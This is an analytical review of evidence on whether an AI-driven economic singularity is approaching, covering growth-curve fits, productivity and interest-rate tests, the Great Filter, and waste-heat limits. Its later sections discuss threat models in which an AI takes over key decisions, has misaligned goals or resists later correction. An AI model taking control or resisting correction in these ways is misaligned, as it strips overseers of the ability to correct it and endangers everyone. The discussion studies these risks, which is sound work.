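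In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) derive hyperbolic growth from a theory in which innovations combine existing things. The number of possible pairs among N people grows with N², so if pairs drive population growth, b is 1. For output, they assume that growth depends on output times population and that population is proportional to the square root of output, which makes b 0.5. Their fitted curves reach infinity in 2084 for population and 2048 for output.

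Neither fit describes the present well. For the years after 2020, the population equation predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year, but the actual increase was 75 million. Bellina and colleagues report a better match for output, but their calculation omits a factor of two. Their fitted curve implies growth of about 7 per cent a year in 2018, more than twice the actual rate. Their figure for world output in 2018 is also about 46 times Roodman's for 2019, far more than different price levels can explain.

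Bellina and colleagues argue more convincingly that the infinity appears only when the equation treats time as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, output is finite at every date, which agrees with Ord's result on generation times. They illustrate this with 27 milestones in the history of the universe and life, from the first stars to the internet. The continuous curve reaches a singularity around 2058, while the stepwise version continues past that date, with the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065. They also point out that their equations contain no limiting factor, such as scarce resources, so the date of the infinity can't be used to predict when growth will slow down.

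| Fit | Data | b | Date of infinity | Stated margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population to 1958 | 1.01 | 2026 | 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population and economic data to 2000 | – | 2052 | 10 |
| Roodman | Output to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| Roodman | Population to 2019 | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population to 2020 | 1 (assumed) | 2084 | 0.6 |
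| Bellina and colleagues | Output to 2018 | 0.5 (assumed) | 2048 | 0.4 |

The dates for population alone span almost 150 years, although the smallest stated margin is about seven months. A margin of error measures how closely the data determine the chosen curve, assuming that curve is the right one. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the 1960 equation also fits reasonably well with the infinity moved to about 2100 and a slightly different exponent.

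The predicted dates also move later as time passes. When Roodman stopped his output series in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it back sixteen years, to 2047. He got 2022 when he used Bradford De Long's older output estimates, again stopping in 2000. Von Foerster and his co-authors had claimed instead that predictions converge on their date over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

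### What a curve can show about a threshold

On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises smoothly with output, with no threshold before output becomes infinite. Even a perfect fit therefore could not show that one invention, such as transformative AI, will change the course of a civilisation. Hanson's steps do contain thresholds, but a new term in his sum cannot be detected until it has grown large, so past output cannot show when the next one will arrive.

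The long-run record is evidence against the belief that growth of a few per cent a year is permanent. The growth rate has risen more than tenfold at least twice, with farming and with industry, so another tenfold acceleration would not be unprecedented. But the industrial acceleration took more than a century, and the agricultural one took far longer. Humankind survived both, though this is weak evidence about the danger of a third, because only survivors can study the record.

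## Present-day productivity, AI research and interest rates

Growth theory predicts that as machines take over human work, productivity will accelerate, more income will go to the owners of machines, and computers and software will make up a growing part of the capital stock. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) used such predictions to build six tests for the United States and concluded that a singularity was not near.

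The detailed results here come from Nordhaus (2017), an earlier version with the same six tests and data up to about 2015. He defines the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests and adds other series to make twelve indicators. It compares each indicator with the range projected from its history up to 2019, assuming its trend levelled off in 2010. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles of that range counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and a higher value counts as strong evidence.

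| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild for computing equipment, strong for software and research |
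| Official statistics hide rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Of the twelve indicators, six were neutral in July, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. If every trend had levelled off in 2010, chance would put about two indicators in the mild category and fewer than one in the strong category. The result leans slightly towards a transformation. But both strong ratings are for series that were rising long before modern AI, and Stanford's method counts a long-running rise that continues as evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

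### Productivity

Nordhaus found that growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the rise over the whole year as 2.1 per cent.

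An extra 0.7 percentage points a year is valuable, but in the growth models the gains come from machines raising output. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that output rose by 2.3 per cent over the latest year and hours worked by 0.2 per cent, so productivity rose mainly because hours barely grew. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds the same pattern over a longer period. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly up to 2025 than between 2013 and 2019, while output growth hardly changed. Firms that shed surplus hours after a recession can produce this pattern without any new technology. Growth in capital input also fell, whereas it should rise if machines are replacing people on a large scale.

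Some evidence suggests that AI has affected particular industries. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth (Fortune, 2026). For the economy as a whole, the contribution was probably still small in 2025. People used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of all work hours by the middle of that year, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI made each of those hours 25 per cent more productive, total output would be about 1.4 per cent higher. This would be a one-off gain, and further growth would require wider use or better AI.

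*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) fits a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 to show how fast the economy would have to grow before an acceleration was unmistakable. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall far outside the model's 99 per cent range, but a quarter at 5 per cent would not. Business output grew at 3.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is unremarkable by this standard.

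The official figures may miss some productivity gains, so Nordhaus looked for signs of them outside the computer industry. For example, if statisticians underestimated how much airlines' computers had improved, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would rise. He found no broad acceleration of this kind up to 2014.

The check does not cover computers and services that consumers buy for themselves, which Nordhaus put at about 2.5 per cent of national output. Underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would hide 0.25 points of growth in the whole economy (2.5 per cent of 10), not the 0.025 points he calculated. That is a quarter of the productivity growth he measured, though very small compared with growth of 20 per cent.

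### Substitution and capital's share of income

Nordhaus's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, depends on what he assumes about technical progress. For 1948–2014, he estimates σ at 1.08 if technical progress raises the productivity of capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 if it can steadily favour one of them. Only the first value would permit capital accumulation to speed up growth. Stanford leaves the test out because timely and consistent estimates of σ are hard to maintain.

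Employment data give a more direct, though partial, view of whether AI is replacing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks a fixed sample of 25,000 American firms. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it has risen by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. The younger group made up only 7.4 per cent of the sample's employment at the start. Other researchers attribute similar patterns to remote work. The figures are consistent with AI replacing entry-level workers, but they aren't evidence that people in general are becoming replaceable.

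Capital's share of income is the strongest of Nordhaus's signals. Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since records began in 1947, leaving 47 per cent for everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share passes 80 per cent. Starting from 47 per cent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate he measured after 2000, the share would reach that level around 2096. This is only about four years earlier than he had estimated, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI.

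However, linear extrapolation is unreliable for a self-reinforcing process. With a constant σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ−1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. Effective capital adjusts for productivity, so a machine that is twice as productive counts as two machines. Nordhaus uses a σ of 1.25 in his simulation, which makes the factor one-fifth. If effective capital per worker grew by 10 per cent a year, capital's share would rise from 47 to 80 per cent in about 75 years. At 30 per cent a year, this would take about 25 years.

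A deeper problem is that this test may not give advance warning of a threshold. In Growiec's model of partial and full automation, labour's share falls only after machines take over the last essential part of the work. A falling share would then be a result of crossing the threshold, and a stable one would give no reassurance. Commenters in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* make a related criticism of Nordhaus, that his method uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technical change. The tests are well suited to detecting a gradual approach but could miss a sudden one.

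### Information capital and investment

Nordhaus tested for an approaching singularity by checking whether the capital stock was growing ever faster relative to output, and found that the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. Stanford dropped this test because the direction of the effect is unclear. Machines might multiply before they raise output much, which would raise the ratio, but in an economy that grows through capital accumulation, each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would lower it. In the worked example, growth of 25 per cent a year also required capital to fall from nearly four years of output to one. Nordhaus's negative result is therefore weak evidence against an approaching singularity.

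His fifth test concerns the kinds of capital an economy owns. Computers and other information equipment fell as a share of American business equipment from 2000 to 2015, and the share has since recovered only to its level of the early 2000s. Software and research have continued to grow as a share of business capital, as they did before the recent advances in AI.

Current investment is rising much faster than these stocks. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested 380 billion dollars in capital in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double. They argue that these firms would risk bankruptcy unless they expected profits to grow correspondingly. In their model, the investment implies that the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This is useful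 evidence of what a few companies believe, since they are risking their own money. But a company may also invest heavily in something it considers a poor investment if it fears losing its market to a rival, and 2.7-fold growth in one sector is much less than a transformation of the whole economy.

The extra 380 billion dollars in 2026 is about 1.3 per cent of American output. Using the formula for capital growth and an output–capital ratio of 0.26, this would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to the growth of the capital stock, even if firms spent all of it in the United States and chips wore out no faster than other capital.

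Investment in AI also raises measured growth during construction, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, so high growth during a building boom is weak evidence of what the machines will later produce. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, describes a dispute over the size of this effect in 2025. Some economists attributed half or more of American growth to AI spending, while others found a minimal effect. Much of the disagreement is about imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on foreign chips, only $30 counts as American output.

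### AI research inside the laboratories

If the research feedback is getting stronger, AI companies should notice it before national statisticians do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. It has not found a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress.

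These two findings are compatible. Suppose research consists of many tasks in fixed proportions and Claude takes over 26 per cent of the work without using any staff time. Staff can then spend all their time on the other 74 per cent, and research runs 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. It would run twice as fast if Claude took over 50 per cent of the work, and ten times as fast at 90 per cent. The real gain at 26 per cent is probably below 1.35, because supervision takes time and Claude may lead some projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

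The index has risen too recently to support a forecast. If it gained another 25 percentage points in the next six months, it would reach about 51 per cent in February 2027. If the odds (work led by Claude divided by the rest) grew by the same factor as before, the index would reach about 92 per cent. The first path would roughly double the speed of research in the simple example, and the second would raise it more than tenfold. The last few per cent may be much harder to automate than the first 25.

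A steady pace of progress requires growing research effort, and AI may now supply part of that effort, so steady progress is consistent with AI contributing to research. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9 per cent, while an explosion would require 15 per cent. On these figures, the feedback from AI capabilities to research is about 60 per cent as strong as an explosion requires.

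With feedback of that strength, an improvement of 1 per cent from some outside source, such as more chips, would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. AI would eventually progress about two and a half times as fast as it would without feedback, but there would be no explosion. Anthropic has not found even a sustained doubling, which suggests that the feedback is weaker than this or too recent to have had its full effect.

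The laboratories are measuring themselves in both cases. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable. The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' own reports. Outside reviewers could check the index by rating a random sample of the same projects, if Anthropic gave them access to its records. A stronger test would be to assign similar projects at random to teams with and without AI and compare the results.

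### The interest-rate test

Financial markets offer evidence that doesn't depend on the AI laboratories. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in a forum post that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. Lenders would then demand more interest, so either expectation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

The size of the effect follows from the welfare formula. Someone who saves one unit of consumption today at the real rate r gets e^(rt) units after t years. Each of those units is worth less than a unit today, for three reasons:

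- The saver discounts future welfare, which multiplies its value by e^(−ρt).
- Humanity may be extinct by then, which multiplies it by the survival probability e^(−mt).
- If consumption grows at the rate g, the saver will be richer and will value an extra unit less, by a factor of e^(−θgt).

Saving one more unit is just worthwhile when the gain from interest cancels all three losses, which gives

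r = ρ + m + θg

If the discount rate is 1 per cent and θ = 1, growth of 2 per cent with no risk of extinction gives a real interest rate of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 per cent. If everyone expected growth of 25 per cent, the rate would be 26 per cent. If they expected growth of 2 per cent and an extinction hazard of 10 per cent a year, it would be 13 per cent.

Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their post. They thought that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), added evidence from surveys in many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

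Stanford tracks the real yield on ten-year American government bonds. It rated this indicator neutral in the June 2026 edition of its tracker and raised the rating to mild evidence in July. Rates are thus high compared with recent history but within the normal range. A ten-year bond issued in 2026 matures in 2036, so investors who expected TAI in 2040 would have no reason to demand a higher yield on it. Thirty-year rates are therefore more informative.

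Even 30-year rates respond weakly to a moderate probability of TAI. The table shows the real rate on a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end, assuming that TAI arrives in ten years or not at all and that the other numbers are the same as in the example. In the first case, TAI would bring growth of 25 per cent a year. In the second, it would kill everyone on arrival.

| Probability that TAI arrives | 30-year rate if TAI brings fast growth | 30-year rate if TAI brings extinction |
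|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.4% | 10.7% |

The two columns nearly match because the bond's payment is almost worthless in either case. After extinction nobody can spend it, and after twenty years of growth at 25 per cent people are so rich that it hardly matters to them. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which TAI does not arrive. If they gave TAI a 10 per cent probability, they would pay about 10 per cent less for the bond, which would raise its annual yield over 30 years by only about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary movements in interest rates could easily hide a change that small. Moderate rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think TAI is nearly certain, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10 per cent chance.

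Traders may also have little reason to correct a market that is wrong about events decades away. The reply is that a trader who expects TAI can bet against 30-year bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to agree, without waiting for TAI to arrive. If the real rate rose by 1 percentage point, the bond in the example would lose about 26 per cent of its value. But the trader has to pay the cost of the bet in the meantime, which could use up the profit if opinion took ten years to change.

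Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that growth means consuming more of the same things, so each extra unit is worth less. But AI might also create products that nobody can buy today. If a treatment that added decades of healthy life went on sale in 2045, people might value money more in that year than now, which would encourage them to save. Fast growth could then coexist with low interest rates. The same could happen if the gains went to a few owners of machines, because most savers would not expect to become richer.

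Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero as machines became superintelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his growth model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output near the singularity. A firm that can earn a rising return on new machines should be willing to pay rising interest to finance them.

High rates are harder to interpret than low ones, because government deficits, central-bank policy, ageing populations and the AI investment boom also affect them. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres push up interest rates even if savers expect nothing unusual from AI. A sharp rise in long-term rates would also not show whether investors expected civilisation to survive the filter. With the values used above, a real rate of 13 per cent could mean ordinary growth with a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, or 12 per cent growth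 with no such risk.

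## Evidence from astronomy and physical limits to growth

Productivity figures and interest rates describe only our own civilisation, which has not yet reached transformative AI. If others have reached it, astronomers may be able to find evidence of what happened to them. Civilisations that survived and whose economies grew ten times faster would soon need more energy and materials than one planet can supply.

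### The silent sky

Hanson based his argument on how life spreads. Species and human societies have tended to move into every habitat they could use, and a few willing individuals are enough to start, even if everyone else prefers to stay. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples in Europe carried on. Hanson expected the same of any civilisation that could travel between the stars, and he put humanity's chance of starting such an expansion within a million years at more than one in a thousand. Colonists would rearrange what they found, perhaps by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and astronomers would notice the change in starlight.

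Astronomers have found no sign of advanced civilisations elsewhere, and lifeless physical processes explain the planets, stars and galaxies they observe. Hanson infers that at least one of the nine steps from a suitable star system to the colonisation of space must be very unlikely, and he calls this obstacle the Great Filter. If humanity has already passed it, the absence of other civilisations is no threat. If the early steps were easy, the filter must lie ahead, which is why Hanson thought that evidence of independent life on Mars would be bad news.

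The pace of evolution on Earth doesn't show which steps were the hardest. Hanson illustrated this with the example of having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases when all five open in time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each. The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth but takes no longer in these cases, because only attempts that finish within the hour are counted. Life could therefore have appeared quickly on Earth and still be extremely rare elsewhere.

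Hanson thought most of the filter probably lies in biology. In his example, nine biological steps take about 30 billion years each on average, 1 per cent of stars suit life, and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation. Each of these eleven obstacles, of which only the last is still ahead, stops roughly 99 candidates out of 100, so together they let through one in 10^22.

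### How lethal the threshold would have to be

Suppose that N other civilisations have reached transformative AI, that each survives it independently with probability q, and that every survivor expands visibly. The chance that none survives, which leaves the sky silent, is

(1−q)^N

| Civilisations that reach the threshold (N) | Chance of silence if q = 50% | Chance of silence if q = 1% | q that gives silence a 50% chance |
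|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^301 | 0.004% | 0.07% |

A threshold that kills half of the civilisations that reach it cannot explain the silence. We would still expect silence if very few civilisations got that far, but then some earlier step would explain it. If 1,000 civilisations reached AI, each would need a 99.93 per cent chance of being stopped by it for silence to be as likely as not. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in general in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, arguing that the puzzle would remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations annihilated themselves.

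Growiec puts the probability of disaster from a misaligned AI at close to 100 per cent. For misaligned AI to be the filter, that estimate would have to hold on every planet, whatever the inhabitants' biology and politics, and almost every civilisation would have to build such an AI without solving alignment. In *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) replied to a correspondent who suggested that dangerous AI might be the filter. He wrote that if the filter lies ahead, humanity has one chance in 10^20 of starting an expanding wave of colonisation.

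AI could more easily be one danger among many than the sole filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) attributes the rarity of advanced life to the statistics of survival in a dangerous universe, not to any single barrier. If civilisations faced ten independent dangers and one in ten survived each, only one in 10 billion would survive them all.

### The missing machines

Another difficulty with AI as the Great Filter is that the AI would outlast its makers. Growiec argues that a misaligned AI is dangerous because it gathers resources for its own goals. Such an AI would have the same reason to use the rest of its solar system and then other stars. Astronomers should be able to see that expansion, just as they would see the expansion of a civilisation that had survived.

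The radio astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, answers that the machines may perish too. He expects superhuman AI within decades, whereas self-sufficient settlements on other planets may take centuries, so a civilisation would face the danger while still confined to one planet. Automated weapons might turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys the makers and their machines. Garrett puts the typical lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years. Under optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, about one such civilisation appears in our galaxy per century, so only one or two exist at any time. Present radio telescopes are unlikely to find them because they cover too little of the sky.

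This explains why nobody has picked up a signal, but not why nobody has arrived. One new civilisation per century adds up to 10 million over the past billion years, and even at 1 per cent of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy takes only about 10 million years. For an even chance that none of them left expanding machines behind, each civilisation would need to have had only about a 1 in 14 million chance of doing so. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

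Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines never become conscious and stop working once low birth rates have led their makers to die out. In his model, a long-run average of 1.35 children per woman leaves fewer than 10,000 people by about the year 3000. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself. The birth rate would also have to stay low in every community for centuries, even though communities with larger families would make up a growing share of the population.

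Machines might also survive without being easy to notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI acts as a "rationality filter", because a rational machine would lack the desire for prestige that drives people to expand. The paper objects that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or study rare forms of life would have good reason to send out small, quiet probes. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that technological acceleration shortens the period in which astronomers could detect a civilisation. Both ideas could explain the missing signals, but they could explain the absence of rebuilt stars and galaxies only if nearly all survivors stayed inconspicuous for ever.

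### Whether the silence is surprising

All these replies assume that there were many civilisations to begin with, which Sandberg and colleagues question. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. In a toy example with nine factors of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−100), or less than 1 in 10^43.

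If the factors are instead unknown and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but a few low factors can make civilisations very rare, and 21 per cent of simulated galaxies are empty. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from published estimates, they found a 30 per cent chance that the expected number of civilisations in our galaxy is below one, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. These percentages reflect how much researchers disagree, not how often life arises. Sandberg and colleagues consider an uncertainty of at least 200 powers of ten reasonable for the origin of life.

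They conclude that the silence is no reason for pessimism about human survival. That conclusion depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that civilisations are rare. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to a nearly perfect AI filter, which one civilisation in 10,000 survives, and 90 per cent to a filter that half survive. The same person gives a 30 per cent probability that no other civilisations have reached the filter and 70 per cent that 1,000 have. The silence then raises the probability of the nearly perfect filter from 10 to 26 per cent. If the person had started with a 90 per cent probability that no others had reached it, the increase would be only from 10 to 11 per cent.

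### Loud and quiet civilisations

Expanding civilisations may also exist that we have not yet seen. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls, and quiet otherwise.

Their evidence for loud civilisations is that humanity seems to have appeared early. If advanced life must pass n hard steps, like the slow locks in the earlier example, the chance that it has appeared by time t is proportional to t^n. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by arguing that loud civilisations will fill the universe, which sets a deadline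 because nobody can evolve independently in space that they already occupy.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which loud civilisations appear and the speed at which they expand. The speed must be high, or we would probably see them. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at 80 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach us only 250 million years before its ships. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that humanity could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

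The filter claim depends on the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes loud. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, that chance must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect another one there today, the chance must be below 1 in 10 million. If half of all civilisations at our stage became loud, we would almost certainly be the first in the galaxy to get this far, and the sky would look as it does now. The absence of visible aliens is therefore compatible with a mild AI filter as well as a severe one.

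These estimates assume that humanity's date is typical of when loud civilisations begin. They also assume that advanced life can evolve around small, long-lived stars. If it cannot, humanity may not be early enough to need an explanation.

### The Industrial Revolution as the filter

The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, places the start of the filter in the past, arguing that industrial growth itself destroys civilisations before they can spread. His position has changed since *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) described a singularity and existential risk from AI as "still science fiction".

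Naudé applies the hard-steps model to economic history. He lists six conditions for the Industrial Revolution: a large population, knowledge, a shift to smaller families, suitable institutions, a culture that applies science, and cheap energy. A statistical test on world output dates the start of the revolution to about 1700. He compares what followed to cancer, in which a cell needs several mutations before it multiplies out of control and eventually kills its host.

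He estimates the time left in several ways. The Doomsday Argument treats anyone alive today as a random member of all the people who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that fewer than 117 billion will follow. At 134 million births a year, that many births would take 873 years. He also treats today as a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation, which is 326 years old and so has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 8 and 12,714 more years. He calculates that waste heat would boil the oceans after about 414 years of growth in energy use, or after about 26 years if a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35 per cent a year.

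The first two estimates use no information about what industry does to the planet, so any harmless activity that began in 1700 would get the same range of 8 to 12,714 years. The output data also give little support for the six steps. When Naudé fits the hard-steps formula to the existing figures up to 1700, he gets an exponent of 0.6 instead of 6. He then reconstructs the figures to match an exponent of 6, so the match cannot count as evidence for six steps.

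The heat estimates contain two slips. Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, which gives 31.5 per cent a year, but he divides by 35 per cent. At 31.5 per cent, the oceans would boil in about 30 years, not 26. His longer estimate uses energy growth of 2.3 per cent, but his conclusion refers to 1.8 per cent, at which the oceans would take about 530 years to boil.

### How soon waste heat would matter

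Even with these corrections, the physical argument deserves attention, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 18 terawatts. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people add P terawatts of heat, the Earth's average temperature in kelvins is therefore roughly

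T = 288 × (1 + P/121,500)^(1/4)

where 288 is today's average, about 15°C. The table shows when waste heat alone would cause a given amount of warming.

| Warming from waste heat | Energy use (today = 1) | Years at 2.3% growth in energy use | Years at 25% growth in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 94 | 200 | 20 |
| 3°C | 285 | 249 | 25 |
| 10°C | 990 | 303 | 31 |
| 85°C (oceans boil) | 12,200 | 414 | 42 |

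If growth is about ten times faster, each limit arrives about ten times sooner. The last row matters little in practice, since the heat would have disrupted the economy long before then. Serious warming would probably come sooner than the table shows, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air.

Output could grow for longer if each unit of it needed less and less energy. With output growing by 25 per cent a year and energy use by 12.5 per cent, waste heat would add 3°C after 48 years, by which time output would have risen about 45,000-fold. Solar power on the ground adds little heat, because the Earth absorbs most of the sunlight anyway. But sunlight is limited to about 6,750 times today's energy use, and energy use growing by 25 per cent a year would reach that limit in 40 years.

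Heat does not rule out a technological singularity, since growth could run at ten times today's rate for a few decades before heat became a serious problem. Industry could also move into space. The Sun gives off about 21 trillion times as much energy as people use, and energy use growing at 25 per cent a year would take 137 years to reach that amount. After that, the speed of light limits growth. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years of expansion it grows by only 0.3 per cent a year.

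A limit to growth need not lead to extinction, because people who saw the planet warming could hold their energy use steady and stay rich. The danger in Naudé's argument depends on the further assumption that nobody can stop the growth, for example because each country fears falling behind its rivals.

### Burning out or settling down

In 2022, Wong and Bartlett proposed that civilisations which approach such limits either burn out or choose stability. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, connect the idea to research on cities, in which economic output Y rises faster than population N:

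Y ∝ N^β, with β above 1

If β is 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. When the extra output attracts more people and funds more innovation, growth becomes hyperbolic and would reach infinity at a finite date. A major innovation can postpone the crisis by opening up a new way to grow, but growth then speeds up again, so the next innovation has to come sooner, and burnout follows if it comes too late.

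The alternative, which Wong and Bartlett call homeostatic awakening, is for a civilisation to give up endless growth and maintain the conditions for its own survival, a third outcome besides acceleration and extinction. Zhang and colleagues also mention escape by migrating to other stars, but think the opportunity may be very narrow, since waste heat could build up faster than a civilisation can spread. They call the step from cities to whole civilisations contestable.

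Like extinction, stability could explain the silence only if it were almost universal. It would also have to last, because a single group that left a stable world could start an expansion. Hanson thought that preventing this would take at least a strong world government. One civilisation could still become stable even if most others did not. From a distance, a world with steady, modest energy use would look much like one whose inhabitants had died out, so astronomers cannot infer from the silence which is more common.

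## Expert estimates and the outcomes in between

Astronomers have no other civilisations to count, so estimates of what will happen to ours depend on judgement. Growiec and Prettner attach a probability to each of the four forks in their tree:

- p1: TAI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: It then takes over the most important decisions.
- p3: After a takeover, its goals are misaligned.
- p4: Its goals are aligned at first, but it resists later correction.

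### From the tree to p(doom)

Two paths lead to doom (extinction or permanent disempowerment). An AI that is misaligned from the start has probability p1·p2·p3. An AI that starts out aligned but resists correction has probability p1·p2·(1−p3)·p4. The world cannot follow both paths, so the two probabilities add up:

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1−p3)·p4

The probabilities of the other outcomes are calculated in the same way. The probability that TAI does not arrive is 1−p1, and the probability that it arrives without a takeover is p1·(1−p2). Explosive growth that people survive requires a takeover by an AI whose goals are good and stay correctable, which has probability p1·p2·(1−p3)·(1−p4).

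The table works this out for three of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, under the names they gave them.

| | Radically Agnostic | Machines of Loving Grace | Grok Will Know Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, p3, p4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| No TAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| TAI without a takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Doom | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Explosive growth with survival | 6% | 11% | 65% |

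Growiec and Prettner chose these values to bring p(doom) close to public estimates by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The values for the four components are the two researchers' own illustrations, not the views of Bengio, Amodei or Musk. As far as the two researchers know, nobody has asked experts to estimate the components.

Doom has a similar probability in all three columns, but the chance of neither doom nor explosive growth is 75 per cent in the first, 70 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. That chance is

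1 − p1·p2

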